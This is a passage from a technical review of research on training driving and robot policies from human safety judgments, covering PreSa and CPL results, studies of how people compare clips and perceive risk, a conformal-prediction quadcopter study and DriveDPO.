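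|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drives, intersection (%) | 87 | 80 | 70 |
| Safe drives, U-turn (%) | 83 | 73 | 55 |
| Safe drives, average (%) | 85 | 77 | 63 |
| Task completion, relative to PreSa | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

These figures come from 10 trajectories per method over three seeds. If that means 10 for each seed, evaluators saw 30 drives per method on each task. Five of the six task percentages fit that total (87 per cent is 26 out of 30), but the sixth, 55 per cent, does not give a whole number of drives. PreSa would then have been safe on 51 of 60 drives and CPL on 46. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points in CPL's favour to 22 in PreSa's, so the two methods could be equally safe.

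On this reading, the lead over Safe RLHF is unlikely to be due to chance. But the calculation treats the drives as independent, and each method's 60 drives came from only six trained policies. If evaluators saw only 10 drives per method on each task, even this lead could be due to chance.

Gong and colleagues conclude that collecting safety judgments separately helps. However, PreSa received three judgments for every pair (one preference and two safety labels), while CPL received one, so PreSa may have done better because it had more labels. They also don't compare PreSa with cloning the segments that people marked safe, which would show whether it improves on simple imitation. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues for the opposite design, on the grounds that real preferences mix several objectives in unknown proportions.

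Evaluators still judged about one in seven of PreSa's drives unsafe. The study therefore shows that the method can learn something from human labels, but not that it can make a car safe enough to use. The policies that produced the data had been trained with cost functions, so the same segments could have had both a computed cost and a human label. Comparing the two would have shown how well computed labels substitute for human ones.

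### How people compare short clips

Benchmark preferences usually come from adding up rewards or costs, while CPL's theory assumes that judges compare regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested which assumption describes people better. (Knox also led the earlier study of reward functions for self-driving.)

Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns \$50 for reaching its destination and loses \$50 for hitting a sheep. Each move costs \$1 or \$2 depending on the road surface, coins add \$1, and roadblocks subtract \$1. After practice games, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

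Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, with an average prediction loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. Neither model predicted individual answers well: the typical probability given to a person's actual answer was 57 per cent for regret and 54 per cent for summed reward, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But people clearly considered more than the rewards in the clip, because among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, they tended to prefer the route that left the van in a better position.

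Knox and colleagues then fitted reward functions to the answers and computed the best policy for each. The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often when there were fewer than about 100 preferences, but both models always led to one when there were about 180 or more. The choice of model may matter more for CPL, which has no separate planning stage.

It is unclear whether this result applies to safety. Participants knew that hitting a sheep cost \$50, whereas someone judging a real drive has to decide how bad a near miss is. The researchers also removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This was a sensible attention check, but it means the data can't be used to measure how differently people weigh accidents.

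Nothing in the game happened by chance, so it did not test whether people ignore luck, as the regret model assumes they do. This matters in the earlier overtaking example, where a judge who ignores luck would blame the driver who overtook on a blind stretch, even though the driver happened to meet nobody. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) develops this idea with training procedures and interfaces that steer people towards a chosen preference model.

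### Near misses and long safe stretches

Suppose a car follows another slightly too closely for a minute, at a safety cost of 0.1 per second. In a second drive of the same length, the car has one near miss, with a cost of 5, but otherwise drives perfectly. The totals are 6 and 5, so a Bradley-Terry judge who adds up costs would call the second drive safer 73 per cent of the time. A judge who remembers only the worst moment would call the first drive safer.

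A fitted cost function could match this second judge by giving a near miss a cost well above 6. It could not represent a judge who considers ten near misses hardly worse than one, because the total cost grows with each near miss. CPL and PreSa fit no cost function, but they have the same limitation because they also add up a score over the steps of a segment.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) gives the peak-end rule from psychology as a reason to expect such judgments. Under this rule, people remember an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. The paper's participants could watch looping videos for as long as they liked, which was meant to reduce this effect.

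A study of motorway driving shows that a rating of the worst moment can leave out a lot. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected 141,628 ratings of short clips from 2,164 people. They used a statistical model to infer how perceived risk rose and fell within each clip, and checked the model against continuous ratings from 25 people in a driving simulator.

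Two of the clips had nearly the same peak risk, 5.4 and 5.1. In the first, the car followed another closely throughout, and the average risk was also 5.4. In the second, the car ahead braked suddenly and the danger then passed, so the average was only 2.8. A model that adds up risk would rate the first clip almost twice as dangerous as the second, while a model that uses only the worst moment would rate them nearly the same.

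However, He and colleagues told people to rate the most dangerous moment, so the study does not show that people would do so unprompted. Anyone who collects safety labels must also choose what the instructions ask people to rate. Labels that describe only the worst moment contain little information about whether a drive stayed within a budget on total cost.

People's ratings also depend on what they see happen. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), viewers rated the riskiness of videos of automated cars approaching minor accidents. The average rating was 4.01 when the video stopped 0.4 seconds before the accident and 4.61 when it included the accident. Hardly anything could have changed in 0.4 seconds, so viewers who fully anticipated the accident would have rated both versions almost the same. Human judges may therefore underrate the danger in a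 segment that ends just before a hazard, much as computed costs do.

The ratings were more strongly associated with how severe viewers expected an accident to be (standardised effect 0.77) than with how likely they thought it was (0.30). Doubling either factor has the same effect on expected cost. Human judges may therefore emphasise rare, severe accidents more than a recorded cost does, which could be an advantage in safety training.

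### Dangers that judges overlook

Human judges can only respond to what they notice. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people seven pairs of paths in a simplified overhead view and compared the answers with a fixed rule that puts safety first, then distance from the target, then path length.

The rule matched 124 of 146 votes, or 85 per cent. A rule that put distance from the target first matched the same number. No pair forced people to choose between safety and progress, so the votes don't show which they put first.

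In the individual votes, all 21 people rejected a path that hit a car, and 20 of 21 rejected one that hit a pedestrian. But 7 of 20 chose a path that hit a cyclist. Pohl and colleagues think the cyclist was probably hard to see in the simplified picture.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would build that oversight into the learned cost. If the collision were the only difference within each pair, the 20 to 1 vote would imply a cost gap of $\ln 20\approx3.0$ for hitting the pedestrian, and the 13 to 7 vote would imply a gap of $\ln(13/7)\approx0.6$ for hitting the cyclist, about a fifth as much. The sample is too small for the exact ratio to mean much, but PreSa's tests, which flipped labels at random, did not cover this kind of consistent error.

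### Choosing between fast and careful driving

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of human safety comparisons. It used pairs of drives recorded in the simulator CARLA. Both cars in a pair drove legally along the same route, but one saved time and left little room for error, while the other was slower and more careful.

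Before comparing 15 pairs, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest watched neither. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks. The analysis used 46 from each group and included only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

People who had seen the crash chose careful driving more often than those who had seen good driving ($p=0.015$). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the person who saw good driving. Neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video.

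Judges can therefore give the same pair of drives different labels, depending on how capable they think the car is. This would make sense if people consider what the car will do next, as in the earlier blind-bend example. A cost function that depends only on the recorded states and actions cannot represent this difference between judges.

Dandekar and colleagues trained CPL on computed preferences rather than the human answers, using a small grid with a cliff where the agent sometimes moved at random. Labels usually, but not always, led to better policies when the simulated judge had accurate beliefs about this randomness. When half the agent's moves were random, labels from the accurate judge led to an average return of −7.4. Labels from a judge that assumed perfect behaviour led to −8.5, because the agent learned to walk too near the cliff. When only a tenth of the moves were random, however,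 the judge that assumed perfect behaviour produced the better policy, with a return of 3.1 against 1.5.

One recommendation is to show judges typical recordings of the current policy before asking for their preferences. A company could do this with its car's existing controller, but it would have no recordings of how the car drives after offline fine-tuning, because nobody has run that policy yet.

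Both drives in each CARLA pair followed the same route, which removes much of the problem of different starting states. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar design, in which people compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles and record the reasons for their choice. Such pairs are easy to produce in a simulator but rare in ordinary driving logs.

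### A quadcopter with human safety labels

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) used safety labels from simulated flights to modify the controller of a real quadcopter. One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 that looked unsafe, for example because the quadcopter flew too close to a table or through a ladder.

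The method treats a new state as suspect if it is close to a state where the labeller stopped a flight, relative to its distance from states in safe flights. A technique called conformal prediction sets the threshold for closeness. If future unsafe flights come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, a new unsafe state is equally likely to rank anywhere among the recorded unsafe states by closeness. Suppose there are 25 recorded unsafe states and the system may miss at most 20 per cent of future ones. The threshold is then the 21st smallest of the 25 closeness scores, and a new unsafe state has at least a 21/26 chance (about 81 per cent) of falling within it.

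The controller plans its path several steps ahead and is not retrained on these labels. When its plan enters a suspect region, a backup controller takes over and steers towards a recorded safe flight. Feldman and colleagues set the system to miss at most 9.6 per cent of unsafe flights. Since 52 per cent of the original flights were unsafe, about 5 per cent of flights would still be unsafe if the backup always worked.

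They then made 30 real flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. The modified controller flew higher above the table and avoided going through the ladder. However, the original controller flew only in simulation, so the tests do not measure how much safer the real quadcopter became. Thirty flights are also too few to confirm a 5 per cent failure rate, because even if none had failed, a true rate of almost 10 per cent would be plausible.

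A separate simulation used automatic collision labels and obstacles that the original controller could not detect. The backup reduced collisions from 52 to 14 per cent of flights. Making the original controller avoid the suspect regions at all times reduced collisions only to 32 per cent, because avoiding them led it into other states where it made new mistakes. The remaining crashes clustered at the corners of obstacles.

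Offline fine-tuning carries the same risk, because a policy that avoids the unsafe behaviour in the logs may do something that nobody has labelled. Feldman and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the original controller running until the warning system issues a warning, so the system keeps monitoring the behaviour it was calibrated for.

People who supervise robots provide another kind of label when they take over. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns these interventions into comparisons between moments of the same run. It assumes that the robot's behaviour either gets steadily worse until the person intervenes, or first improves and then declines. This could help locate the action that made a run unsafe, if the assumption fits the supervisor. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) instead uses corrections to update a robot's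 safety constraints while it operates, so it is not an offline method.

### DPO for driving plans

*DriveDPO* (2025) applies DPO to a driving policy that chooses among candidate paths in a given scene. The method samples several paths from the current policy and pairs a preferred path with a rejected one. Both are similar to the human driver's path, but the preferred path is safe and the rejected path falls below a safety threshold. Choosing pairs this way made the policy significantly safer than choosing them naively. This is evidence that a path can closely resemble good driving and still be dangerous, which simple imitation may miss.

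But the safety judgments are computed, and the method needs a score for paths that nobody drove. Because both paths start in the same scene and each counts as a single choice, the problem is closer to comparing two answers to one prompt than two long drives. The tests include NAVSIM, which scores a short planned path against recorded traffic, so the other vehicles do not react to the car and its errors cannot build up over a whole journey.

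*GRAPE* (2024) uses preference alignment mainly to help robot policies generalise, rather than to bring a trained policy within a cost budget.

None of these studies fine-tuned an existing control policy offline on people's judgments of which drive was safer and then measured the resulting policy's cost. The table shows which part of that problem the closest studies address. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine the states it faces next.

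| Study | Source of safety judgments | Use in training | Where the policy ran | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues (human study) | People's safety labels | Offline fine-tuning | Closed loop in a simulator | Fine-tuning on labels, without cost preferences |
| Dandekar and colleagues | People's choices between fast and careful drives | None | No policy trained on the answers | How people make safety comparisons |
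| Feldman and colleagues | One person's decisions to stop a flight | None; the labels trigger a backup controller | Closed loop in a simulator and on a real quadcopter | Safety labels, without fine-tuning |
| *DriveDPO* | A computed safety score | DPO on paths sampled from the current policy | Tests include recorded scenes in NAVSIM | DPO for safety, without human judges |
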